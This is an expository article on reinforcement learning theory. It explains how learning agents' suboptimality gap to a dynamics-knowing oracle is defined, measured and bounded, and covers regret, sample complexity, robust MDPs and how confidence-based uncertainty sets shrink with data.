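# How Learning Agents Close the Gap to an Oracle That Knows the Dynamics, and How Robust Agents Improve with Data

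## What the gap is and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act repeatedly and learn from the results. An agent is any program or controller that observes its situation, chooses an action, collects a reward and ends up in a new situation. The new situation depends partly on chance, and the agent usually starts without knowing the probabilities, which are called the *dynamics* of the environment. An agent that knew the dynamics, called an *oracle*, could calculate the best behaviour without learning. Theorists study the gap between what a learning agent earns and what the oracle earns, and how quickly it shrinks as data accumulate.

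The question matters most where data are expensive. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give clinical trials, online advertising and autonomous systems as examples in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. They also point out that early analyses of the main learning algorithms dealt with the limit of infinitely many samples, which offers little guidance on how a learner performs with limited data.

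A learner often has to act while its knowledge is still poor. Some agents therefore plan for the worst case. They keep a set of all the dynamics that are plausible given the data, choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable dynamics in the set, and narrow the set as more data come in. Such an agent gives up some reward early in exchange for a lower bound on its performance. Whether it ever earns as much as the oracle depends on whether the set shrinks towards the true dynamics, and how fast the set shrinks depends on the data.

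### A choice between two routes

The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier ones.

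A very small MDP is enough to show most of the ideas. An agent repeatedly makes the same trip, and each trip is one *episode*. At the start it picks one of two routes. The safe route always ends at a place where the reward is 0.5. The uncertain route leads with probability $p$ to a place where the reward is 1, and otherwise to a place where the reward is 0. The outcome of one trip does not affect the next. The agent knows the reward at each place but does not know $p$, which is 0.6. Most of the theory likewise assumes that the agent knows the rewards but not the dynamics. Chen and colleagues make this assumption and remark that dropping the assumption of known rewards changes little.

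A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, and it varies by chance between episodes even when the policy stays the same. The *value* of a policy, $V^\pi$, is its expected return. Always taking the safe route has value 0.5, and always taking the uncertain route has value 0.6. A policy that takes the uncertain route with probability $x$ has value $0.5 + 0.1x$.

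The trip involves a single decision. Most problems involve many, and then it matters how far ahead rewards count. In an episodic problem the agent acts for a fixed number of steps $H$, the *horizon*. In a problem with no natural end, theorists usually weight a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

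where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent collects $t$ steps after the start while it follows $\pi$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. That number is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. There is also an older reading of the discount factor. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it to the 1950s: at every step the process stops for good with probability $1-\gamma$. The expected number of steps is then exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$.

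Grand-Clément's notes contain an infinite-horizon problem, similar to the two-route problem, that shows how a repeated mistake adds up over a long horizon. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other leads there with probability $1-p$; otherwise the agent lands in a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead straight back to the start. With $p = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing the better action has a value of about 2.84, and always choosing the worse one has a value of about 1.89. The worse action lowers the chance of reaching the good state by only 0.2 in a single round, but repeating it in every round lowers the value by about 0.95.

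### What the oracle knows and what it does not

The oracle knows $P$ and plans with it, so it needs no samples. In an episodic problem it can work backwards, finding the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the start. With discounting it can use *value iteration*, which starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly improves it by looking one step ahead. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 690 passes are enough to cut the error a thousandfold, however many states there are. In MDPs with finitely many states and actions, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, and its value is the optimal value $V^*$. In the two-route problem the oracle takes the uncertain route every time, and $V^* = 0.6$.

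The oracle's average of 0.6 is well below both the 1 that the uncertain route sometimes yields and the average a clairvoyant would earn. A clairvoyant who knew in advance when the uncertain route would yield 1 would take it on those trips, which are 60% of the total, and collect 0.5 from the safe route on the rest, for an average of 0.8. The oracle knows the probabilities but not the outcomes, and because the trips are independent, a record of past trips would not help it. The 0.2 difference is due to chance, and the theory does not include it in a learner's gap to the oracle.

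A learner faces both *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. A definition quoted in *Machine Learning* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to inherently random effects and epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge about the best model. The outcome of the next trip is an aleatoric uncertainty, and the value of $p$, 0.6 or 0.4, is an epistemic one that the oracle does not have. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) separates two risks in the same way. Some actions are dangerous in the environment itself, however much the agent learns, but the risk of acting on unreliable estimates fades as data accumulate.

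Data remove an agent's ignorance of the dynamics only if they come from the part of the environment that the agent is ignorant about. Many authors therefore go slightly too far when they define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample with a hidden binary fact. Data from the situations in which the system normally operates carry no information about the fact at any sample size, yet one observation from elsewhere settles it. Similarly, in the two-route problem, an agent that takes the safe route a million times learns nothing about $p$, whereas a few trips on the other route would give it some information.

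### Gap, regret and sample complexity

The *suboptimality gap* of a policy $\pi$ is $V^* - V^\pi$, with both values computed under the true dynamics. The gap is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ for an agent on the safe route and zero for an agent on the uncertain route. The learner cannot calculate its own gap because $V^*$ depends on $p$, which it does not know.

The gap compares expected returns, so an agent with a larger gap can still receive more reward in a single episode. The uncertain route gives no reward four times in ten, and in those episodes the agent with a gap of 0.1 receives 0.5 while the agent with a gap of zero receives nothing. Comparing realised rewards would mix a policy's quality with its luck, and a poor policy could appear to beat the oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore use mean rewards, which also guarantees that the gap is never negative.

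An agent that learns as it goes will use a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$, one per episode. Its *regret* is the sum of their gaps:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right).$$

In the two-route problem, regret is 0.1 times the number of trips on the safe route. An agent that never leaves the safe route has a regret of 10 after 100 trips and 100 after 1,000. An agent that eventually settles on the uncertain route stops accumulating regret. Theorists hope to prove that regret grows more slowly than $K$, because the average gap per episode then falls towards zero.

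*Sample complexity* answers a different question: how many samples does the agent need before it can name a good policy? A sample is one observed transition, that is, a state, an action and the state that followed. The agent collects its samples and outputs a policy $\hat\pi$, and the requirement is

$$\Pr\left(V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated gap and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. Such a guarantee means little for one environment taken alone. An agent with "take the uncertain route" built into it satisfies the requirement at $p = 0.6$ with no data whatever, and loses 0.5 on every trip if $p$ turns out to be 0. Results on sample complexity therefore cover a whole class of MDPs, and the agent has to succeed in whichever one it faces.

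Definitions differ slightly in where the agent starts. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) requires the gap to be at most $\varepsilon$ from every state when the agent learns from a simulator. For fixed datasets, Chen and colleagues average the gap over a distribution of starting states. The two definitions agree for the two-route problem because it has only one starting state.

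Regret adds up the agent's shortfall in every episode. Sample complexity counts only the samples the agent needs to learn a good final policy, however badly it performs while learning. A bound on regret also gives a bound on the gap. Suppose the agent picks one of its $K$ past policies uniformly at random and keeps it. The expected gap of that policy is the expected regret divided by $K$. When every episode starts in the same state, the gap is also at most the expected regret divided by $K\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the gap of the retained policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$.

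### Where the samples come from

How hard it is to learn $p$ depends on who chooses which route to sample.

With a *simulator*, also called a generative model, the agent picks any state and action and receives a next state drawn from the true dynamics. It can sample the uncertain route 500 times before making a real trip, and a poor outcome uses up only a query. This is an idealisation, although simulators do exist for driving, robotics and games. Chen and colleagues value this setting because it removes the problem of reaching informative states and leaves only the statistical problem.

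With a *fixed dataset*, the setting known as offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from actions that other people or programs chose, and it cannot collect more data. Its performance then depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data sample the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit. A log of 1,000 trips that all took the safe route has no coverage of the uncertain route, which is optimal when $p = 0.6$. If $p$ were 0.4, the safe route would be optimal and the same log would cover the optimal policy fully. An agent that has only the log cannot tell whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.4.

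In *online* learning the agent gathers its own data by acting, and the reward it earns in each episode counts. Trying the uncertain route loses no expected reward when $p = 0.6$. If $p$ were 0.3, each try would lose 0.2 on average, and the agent has to decide whether to try before it knows which is the case. Later samples also depend on earlier choices, which complicates the statistics. Regret is the natural measure in this setting because it includes the reward the agent loses while experimenting.

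### Three ways to act on incomplete knowledge

Suppose we have some data on the uncertain route, which give an estimate of 0.6 for $p$ and a plausible range from 0.45 to 0.75. In a larger MDP, the range becomes an *uncertainty set*, a collection of candidate dynamics around the estimated ones.

The *plug-in* policy is the one that would be optimal if the estimate were exactly right. It compares 0.6 with 0.5 and takes the uncertain route. The forecast of its earnings can be too high. If the first three trips on the uncertain route all pay, the estimate of $p$ is 1, and the agent expects to earn 1 per trip when it will average 0.6. More data help, but *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) constructs an MDP in which, at every finite sample size, the plug-in forecast is not a lower bound on actual performance at any confidence level above 75%.

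The *optimistic* policy is optimal under the most favourable dynamics in the set. It compares 0.75, the top of the range, with 0.5, so it also takes the uncertain route. It would do so even if the estimate were 0.45, as long as the top of the range stayed above 0.5. Its errors tend to correct themselves, because acting on an optimistic guess produces data that test it.

The *robust* policy has the best worst-case return over the set. Grand-Clément writes the problem as

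$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi, P),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set and $R(\pi, P)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. One can picture a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the dynamics. The robust agent compares 0.45 with 0.5 and takes the safe route. If the true $p$ lies in the range, it can count on at least 0.5 per trip. At $p = 0.6$ this caution costs it 0.1 on every trip, while the other two agents lose nothing. At $p = 0.45$, which the data have not ruled out, it would be the only one of the three without a gap, and the others would each be losing 0.05.

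## Measuring the gap from an agent's returns

The agent in the two-route problem cannot calculate its own gap, but the person who wrote the simulator can calculate it for any agent, because they know $p$ and so know that the oracle averages 0.6. Published learning curves often show only raw scores, and a score of 0.58 means little to a reader who does not know what the oracle would earn.

### The procedure

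The experimenter first computes $V^*$ by dynamic programming on the true dynamics. The oracle must optimize the same objective as the agent, including the starting states, horizon and discount factor. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) treats optimality as relative to $\gamma$ for this reason. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later. The later reward is worth 0.70 with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the agent should take the immediate one, but it is worth 1.81 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent should wait. An agent that learned perfectly with 0.9 will therefore show a gap against an oracle that uses 0.99, and more data will not remove it.

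The experimenter then freezes the agent's current policy and finds its value under the true dynamics. In a small MDP this calculation is exact. The value of each state equals its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the states that follow, which gives one linear equation per state:

$$V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi,$$

where $r_\pi$ holds the expected rewards and $P_\pi$ the transition probabilities under the policy. In a large MDP the experimenter runs the frozen policy for many evaluation episodes and averages the returns. The agent must not learn from these episodes, and they do not count as samples.

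Subtracting the result from $V^*$ gives one gap. The experimenter repeats the calculation as the agent collects more data, repeats the whole experiment with fresh random numbers, and plots the average gap against the number of samples. Theorists often count samples per state and action, so 100 on the horizontal axis can mean 9,000 transitions in an MDP with 30 states and 3 actions.

Independent runs matter because learning involves luck. Suppose an agent tries the uncertain route nine times, then takes it forever if at least five of those trips succeed and takes the safe route forever otherwise. With $p = 0.6$, it ends up on the safe route, with a gap of 0.1, in about 27% of runs and has no gap in the rest, so the average gap is 0.027. An experimenter who does only five runs has a 21% chance of seeing no gap in any of them and reporting a gap of zero. With 100 runs, the standard error of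 the average is about 0.004.

### Evaluation noise

Evaluation episodes add noise of their own. Consider a policy that takes the uncertain route on 90% of trips. Its value is 0.59 and its gap is 0.01, but each return is 0, 0.5 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. The average of $n$ returns has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.47}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

After 100 returns, the standard error is 0.047, nearly five times the gap of 0.01. It takes about 2,200 returns to make the standard error as small as the gap, and about 17,000 for an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A gap of 0.001 needs about a hundred times as many returns. The experimenter has to collect a new set of returns for every point on the curve in every run.

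Much of this noise cancels if the oracle and the agent face the same random outcomes. On each trip, the simulator draws one outcome for the uncertain route and uses it for both policies. They take the same route on 90% of trips, and on those trips their returns are equal. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.16, so about 2,000 trips are enough instead of 17,000. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It runs every policy on one shared schedule of starting states and random disturbances, and computes confidence intervals by resampling the paired trajectories.

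Problems without an end bring a bias that extra returns do not reduce. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an evaluation that stops after 100 steps leaves out 37% of the total weight of future rewards. Ouerdane and colleagues correct for this by adding the oracle's value at the state where the evaluation stops. In terms of rewards, they estimate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V^*(s_T)\right]$$

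and subtract it from $V^*(s_0)$. The optimal policy then has a gap of zero however short the evaluation. The correction also credits the agent with perfect play after step $T$, so it can understate the true gap but never overstate it.

### Different curves, different rankings

Researchers plot the current policy's gap, the regret so far, or the reward collected during training. These measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose agent A takes the safe route for 200 trips and the uncertain route from then on, while agent B takes the uncertain route on 80% of trips from the start and never improves.

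| | A after 500 trips | B after 500 trips | A after 2,000 trips | B after 2,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of current policy | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Regret | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Expected training reward | 280 | 290 | 1,180 | 1,160 |

A has the better policy from trip 201 onwards, but B has the lower regret until trip 1,000. Expected training reward always ranks the agents the same way as regret, because the two add up to the oracle's expected reward. Recorded reward can rank them differently. After 500 trips the difference between the agents' recorded totals has a standard deviation of about 13, so A has the higher total in roughly one experiment in five despite its larger regret.

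Training reward is even more misleading when the agent explores with one policy and outputs another. A learner may earn low reward because it spends its training ruling out routes it suspects are bad, and still output a policy with a small gap.

Ouerdane and colleagues use "regret" differently, to mean the difference between a single trained policy's immediate cost and the oracle's, summed along a trajectory. Their formula compares both costs at the same state, so it ignores how an action affects later states. If every control action adds to the cost, a controller that never acts would have a regret of zero or less by this measure, even if it let the system drift away. Their optimality gap does not have this defect.

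Plotting the gap on logarithmic axes shows how fast it shrinks. If the gap is about $C n^{-\alpha}$ after $n$ samples, then

$$\log(\text{gap}) = \log C - \alpha \log n,$$

which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A gap that falls from 0.08 at 1,000 samples to 0.008 at 100,000 has dropped tenfold while the data grew a hundredfold, so the slope is $-1/2$. Regret behaves differently on the same axes. If the gap shrinks like $k^{-1/2}$ with the episode number $k$, regret grows like $K^{1/2}$ and its line has slope $+1/2$. A regret line with slope 1 means that the gap is not shrinking.

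Evaluation noise can make the line flatten out while the agent is still improving. Once the gap is smaller than the standard error, some estimates come out negative and have no logarithm, and the rest are too large. In small problems, the measured slope can also depend on when the experiment stops. The agent that tries the uncertain route and then commits has an average gap of 0.027 after 9 tries and about 0.002 after 99, which suggests a slope of $-1$. After 999 tries the average gap is below a billionth, because the chance of a wrong commitment falls exponentially with the number of tries. An experimenter who stopped at 99 tries would have reported a single exponent, though none describes the whole curve.

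### Substitutes for the oracle

Dynamic programming needs a list of every state, and for most benchmarks nobody had made one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built such lists for 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video-game suite and 33 small grid mazes. (Their "effective horizon" measures how hard a task is, and differs from $1/(1-\gamma)$.) Their program enumerated every state, sometimes tens of millions, and they shortened some games to keep the number manageable. These tables, called BRIDGE, let them check whether an agent had reached the exact optimum. PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network, did so within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 environments.

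A gap of zero in BRIDGE is weaker evidence than it may seem. In 104 of its 155 environments, an agent plays optimally if it always picks the action that would have the best average outcome if all later actions were random. All 155 are deterministic, so an agent learns everything about a transition by seeing it once and has no probabilities to estimate. The environments still test exploration and planning well.

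Pharos, a later tool from Conserva, Sasso and Rauber's *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025), can add randomness by making the environment repeat the agent's previous action with some probability. The value of a state then depends on the previous action too, so the table has to record that action. Conserva and colleagues computed exact values for environments with millions of states and plotted regret for two agents, a simple one that stores a separate estimate for every state and action, and a neural network. The simple agent did better in grid worlds with fewer than 100 states. The neural network did better in versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, and the simple agent did not solve Breakout in the time allowed.

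They also tested whether standard measures of an MDP's difficulty predict the neural network's regret. Across all their environments, a linear model that combined the measures with the type of input explained only 9% of the variation in regret. The same MDP could be easy or hard depending on whether the network received images or a list of numbers. Each of their averages covers only five runs. The table gives the exact gap, but it does not show how quickly a neural network will close it.

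Other researchers start from the answer and build a problem around it, which they call *converse optimality*. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, give conditions under which a chosen value function and policy are optimal for a system with random disturbances. A case without randomness shows the idea. Let the state $s$ be a number, let each step cost $s^2 + a^2$, and suppose the designer wants the lowest possible total cost from $s$ to be $2s^2$. The construction gives the dynamics $s' = 1.225s + a$. The best action is $-0.816s$, which brings the state to $0.408s$, and the costs add up as intended:

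$$s^2 + (0.816s)^2 + 2(0.408s)^2 = 2s^2.$$

An agent that learned the action $-s$ would pay about $2.106s^2$, so it is 5% worse than the optimum.

Ouerdane and colleagues used such problems to test five standard algorithms that train neural networks. On simulated robot arms, TD3 came closest to the optimum when starting positions were random, and PPO came closest by a large margin when the starting position was fixed. On simulated vehicles with delayed controls and 700-step episodes, PPO was near the optimum and the other four were far from it. They also report an earlier experiment on 160 generated problems that compared two versions of PPO, which differed only in the optimiser that adjusts the network. The variance of their costs relative to the optimum differed by a factor of about 2.6. Raw scores from 160 different problems would not have been comparable in this way. The problems are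 artificial, and many have quadratic value functions, so an algorithm's gap on them may not carry over to tasks that were not designed to have a known optimum.

An experimenter with a simulator can also run a strong planner in it and use the planner's score as the reference. When the agent cannot see the whole state, this reference can be too low or too high, so *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports two. The first uses hand-written, verified models with the same approximate planner as the learning agent. Because that planner has a limited budget, agents with learned models sometimes score higher than the reference, which makes their gap negative. The second sees the hidden state and plans exactly, so even a perfect learner with only partial observations has a gap.

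Researchers can also measure language-model agents against an optimum if they control the task. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) simulated a coding task whose true probabilities they knew. They asked a language model to estimate the probabilities and solved the MDP with its estimates. The resulting decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it made the decisions itself. The gap in that task came from poor planning, so more data about the dynamics would not have closed it.

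Their customer-support experiments show how a solved model can fail as an oracle. They reduced each conversation to a few facts and solved the resulting MDP, so the solution is optimal only for the states they chose. A controller that followed this solution without a language model completed 79% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 on its own completed 96%. The solution minimised the number of customer turns, which is not quite the same as completing tasks, but the controller's completion rate is still not an upper bound on what an agent can achieve.

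Often the only reference is the best score on record. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a minimum and a maximum return for each of its tasks. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, these are −529 and 8,718. An agent that scores 8,500 has reached 97% of that maximum, but if the true optimum were 12,000, it would have reached only 71%, and the scores alone would not show this. Measuring against a theoretical ceiling can instead make the gap look larger than it is. The same paper lists a range of 0 to 1,000 for every task it takes from the DeepMind Control Suite, but a robot that has to swing a pole upright before it earns full reward cannot reach 1,000.

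### A certificate that needs no oracle

An agent outside a simulator has no $V^*$ to subtract from, but it can bound its own gap. If $U$ is an upper bound on $V^*$ and $L$ is a lower bound on the value of its policy, then

$$V^* - V^\pi \le U - L.$$

An agent whose uncertainty set contains the true dynamics can compute both bounds. $U$ is the best-case value of the optimistic policy, and $L$ is the worst-case value of the agent's own policy. If $p$ plausibly lies between 0.45 and 0.75, $U$ is 0.75. The robust policy takes the safe route, so $L$ is 0.5 and the agent knows its gap is at most 0.25. The true gap is 0.1.

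The bound can stay loose even when there is enough data to identify the best route. If the range for $p$ narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65, the uncertain route is optimal for every $p$ in that range, so an agent that takes this route has no gap. But $U - L$ is still 0.10, because $U$ is calculated at the top of the range and $L$ at the bottom.

*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) uses this difference to decide when an agent should stop learning. The agent learns from a simulator and tries to maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited future. In each round it doubles the number of samples it draws for every state-action pair, estimates the dynamics, and solves the estimated MDP for several discount factors. It computes $U$ and $L$ for each discount factor and stops when the smallest difference is at most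 $\varepsilon$. The upper bound is harder to obtain because it must hold for every policy, including those the agent has never considered.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The number of samples per state and action is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\text{span} + 1}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The *span* is the extra total reward that an optimal agent collects by starting in the best state instead of the worst, and the agent does not have to know it in advance. A stopping rule is especially useful for average rewards. A bound on regret gives a bound on the gap in episodic problems, but Zurek and Chen point out that no such general conversion exists for average rewards.

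The constants make the rule impractical as written. Its bounds contain a factor equal to 96 times terms that grow slowly with the data, and one part of the bounds contains the square of that factor. With ten states, two actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 470 in the first round and about 8,600 in the last. If the span is 1, the formula above suggests about 200 samples per state and action, but the stopping rule with its published constants gives about $5 \times 10^{18}$. The result shows that an agent can certify its gap at close to the best possible rate, but a usable certificate needs much tighter bounds.

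### Four learners on the same tasks

The worst-case value that a robust agent computes is meant to be a lower bound of this kind, and an experimenter who knows the true dynamics can check whether it is. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, and also measured how well the policies performed. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It gathers data with the optimistic policy, which draws it towards actions it has not yet ruled out, and updates an interval for every transition probability. It then computes the robust policy for those intervals. The user can stop the learning at any time and take the latest robust policy.

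Their own method uses *linearly updating intervals*. Each interval starts at 0.0001 to 0.9999, and the agent treats this starting range as if it rested on 5 to 10 earlier samples. When $k$ of $N$ new samples show a given transition and the data agree with the current intervals, each end of the interval moves to

$$\frac{10 \times \text{old end} + k}{10 + N}.$$

If six of ten trips on the uncertain route pay, the interval for $p$ becomes 0.30 to 0.80. If 60 of 100 pay, it becomes 0.55 to 0.64. When the data contradict the current intervals, the agent gives the old range a weight of 5 instead of 10.

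Suilen and colleagues compared this method with three others. One builds intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. Another is a plug-in method, which uses only point estimates. The third is a modified version of UCRL2, an established learning algorithm with its own confidence set. They ran all four methods 100 times on each of six tasks: a chain of 30 states, a simplified aircraft collision problem, a slippery grid, a choice among 99 gambles, and a betting game in a favourable and an unfavourable version. They reported the true performance of the robust policy, plotted beside the optimum, and the difference between the performance the agent predicted and its true performance. A positive difference means the agent overestimated its performance.

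On the chain, each action either moves the agent one state forward or sends it back to the start. The probability of moving forward is 0.95 for the best action, 0.5 for the second and 0.05 for the third. The agent has to reach the end in as few steps as possible, and an oracle needs about 68 on average. Taking the second action only in the last state before the end raises the average to about 130, so one bad estimate can nearly double the number of steps. The linearly updating and Hoeffding agents both made such mistakes after about 5 trajectories and found the optimal policy after about 100. UCRL2 got worse after about 1,000 trajectories and needed about 100,000 to become optimal.

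Linearly updating intervals were the first to reach the optimal policy on every task. The benefit of caution was clearest in the unfavourable betting game, where the agent wins each bet with probability 0.2 and the oracle therefore never bets. The three agents that plan for the worst case did not bet either, but early data misled the agent with point estimates, which needed almost 10,000 trajectories to recover. That agent was also the most likely to overestimate its own performance, while the interval methods usually did not overestimate theirs.

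In a further test, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 trajectories. They capped the weight of old data so that the agents could adapt, and left out the Hoeffding method because its guarantee assumes a fixed environment. Only the agent with linearly updating intervals became optimal both before and after the change.

These comparisons do not show how quickly an agent with valid confidence sets would learn, because neither of the fast methods had them. The width of a linearly updating interval shrinks roughly like $1/N$, while the random error of an estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 10,000 trips on the uncertain route in one batch, the interval for $p$ is 0.001 wide but the standard error of the estimate is 0.005, so the interval contains the true $p$ only about 8% of the time.

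The Hoeffding intervals are said to contain all the true probabilities at once, with probability at least 99% in the experiments, but they are too narrow to guarantee this. To cover many transitions at once, one should divide the allowed error rate of 1% among them, which widens each interval a little. Suilen and colleagues instead divide the half-width of the interval, which makes it far narrower. For the chain, which has about 180 transitions, the correct half-width after 1,000 samples of an action is about 0.072 and theirs is about 0.0003, while the standard error for a probability of 0.95 is 0.007. They also centre the intervals on estimates that starting assumptions pull towards one half, although Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequencies. They call the guarantee a direct application of the inequality, and the appendix proves only the two theorems about linearly updating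 intervals.

UCRL2's intervals, by contrast, were much too wide. Its radius limits the total error over all possible next states, but the modified version applies the full radius to each transition separately. After a million total steps on the chain, the interval for an action in a given state still excludes almost nothing if the agent has taken that action there fewer than about 8,500 times. With 8,500 samples, a correct Hoeffding interval would have a half-width of about 0.025. The thousandfold difference on the chain is therefore between an agent with intervals that were much too narrow and one with intervals that were much too wide. The experiment did not include an agent with intervals of the right width.

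## How the set of plausible dynamics narrows as samples arrive

The right width for an interval depends on how often the agent has tried the action. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the agent counts how many times it has taken the action there, $n(s,a)$, and how many of those times the next state was $s'$, $n(s,a,s')$. The ratio

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

is the *empirical distribution* of the next state. It is the usual centre of the uncertainty set, and the counts also determine the radius.

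### One unknown probability

Suppose the agent has taken the uncertain route $n$ times, and $\hat p$ is the fraction of those trips that paid. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $\hat p$ is far from $p$:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get an interval that fails with probability at most $\delta$, we set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$:

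$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality requires independent trips that all have the same $p$, but it requires no knowledge of $p$ itself. With $\delta = 0.05$, and if 60% of the trips pay, the agent gets these ranges:

| Trips $n$ | Half-width | Range for $p$ | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.17 to 1.00 | safe route |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.46 to 0.74 | safe route |
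| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.56 to 0.64 | uncertain route |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.59 to 0.61 | uncertain route |

Halving the width of the range takes four times as many trips. The range narrows gradually, but the robust agent's gap stays at 0.1 until the bottom of the range passes 0.5, then drops to zero. The drop comes after 185 trips if the observed fraction is exactly 0.6.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, $p = 1/2$. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance $p(1-p)$ and gives the half-width

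$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

With 1,000 samples, the Bernstein width for an event with probability 0.01 is 0.011, about a quarter of the Hoeffding width. For $p = 0.6$ it is 0.045, slightly wider than Hoeffding's. The agent does not know the true variance, so it uses an empirical version of the bound, which substitutes the observed variance and has larger constants. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lists both versions beside Hoeffding's inequality.

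### Many possible next states

When an action has $S$ possible next states, the most common uncertainty set is the *L1 ball*, which contains every distribution whose absolute differences from $\hat P$ sum to at most a radius $\psi$. This sum can never exceed 2. An adversary confined to the ball can move up to $\psi/2$ of probability from good next states to bad ones.

Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, derive the radius from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequency of any group of next states exceeds its true probability. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each group, because the next state is either in the group or not. There are $2^S - 2$ groups, leaving out the empty one and the one with every state, and adding up their chances of failure gives

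$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}.$$

With two next states, this is exactly the Hoeffding interval, as *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves. With many, the radius is about $\sqrt{1.4\,S/n}$. After 1,000 samples of one action, with $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.09 for 2 next states, 0.38 for 100 and 1.18 for 1,000. To keep the radius the same, the samples per state-action pair must grow in proportion to $S$. The number of pairs also grows with $S$, so the whole dataset must grow roughly with $S^2$.

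The L1 error grows like $\sqrt{S}$, as Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, so a better proof would not remove that factor. If 100 next states are equally likely, the average L1 error after 1,000 samples is about 0.25. The error is smaller if an action leads to only a few states. Separate Bernstein intervals for each next state automatically tighten in this case, because the widths for next states that never occur shrink like $1/n$.

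Other shapes make different assumptions:

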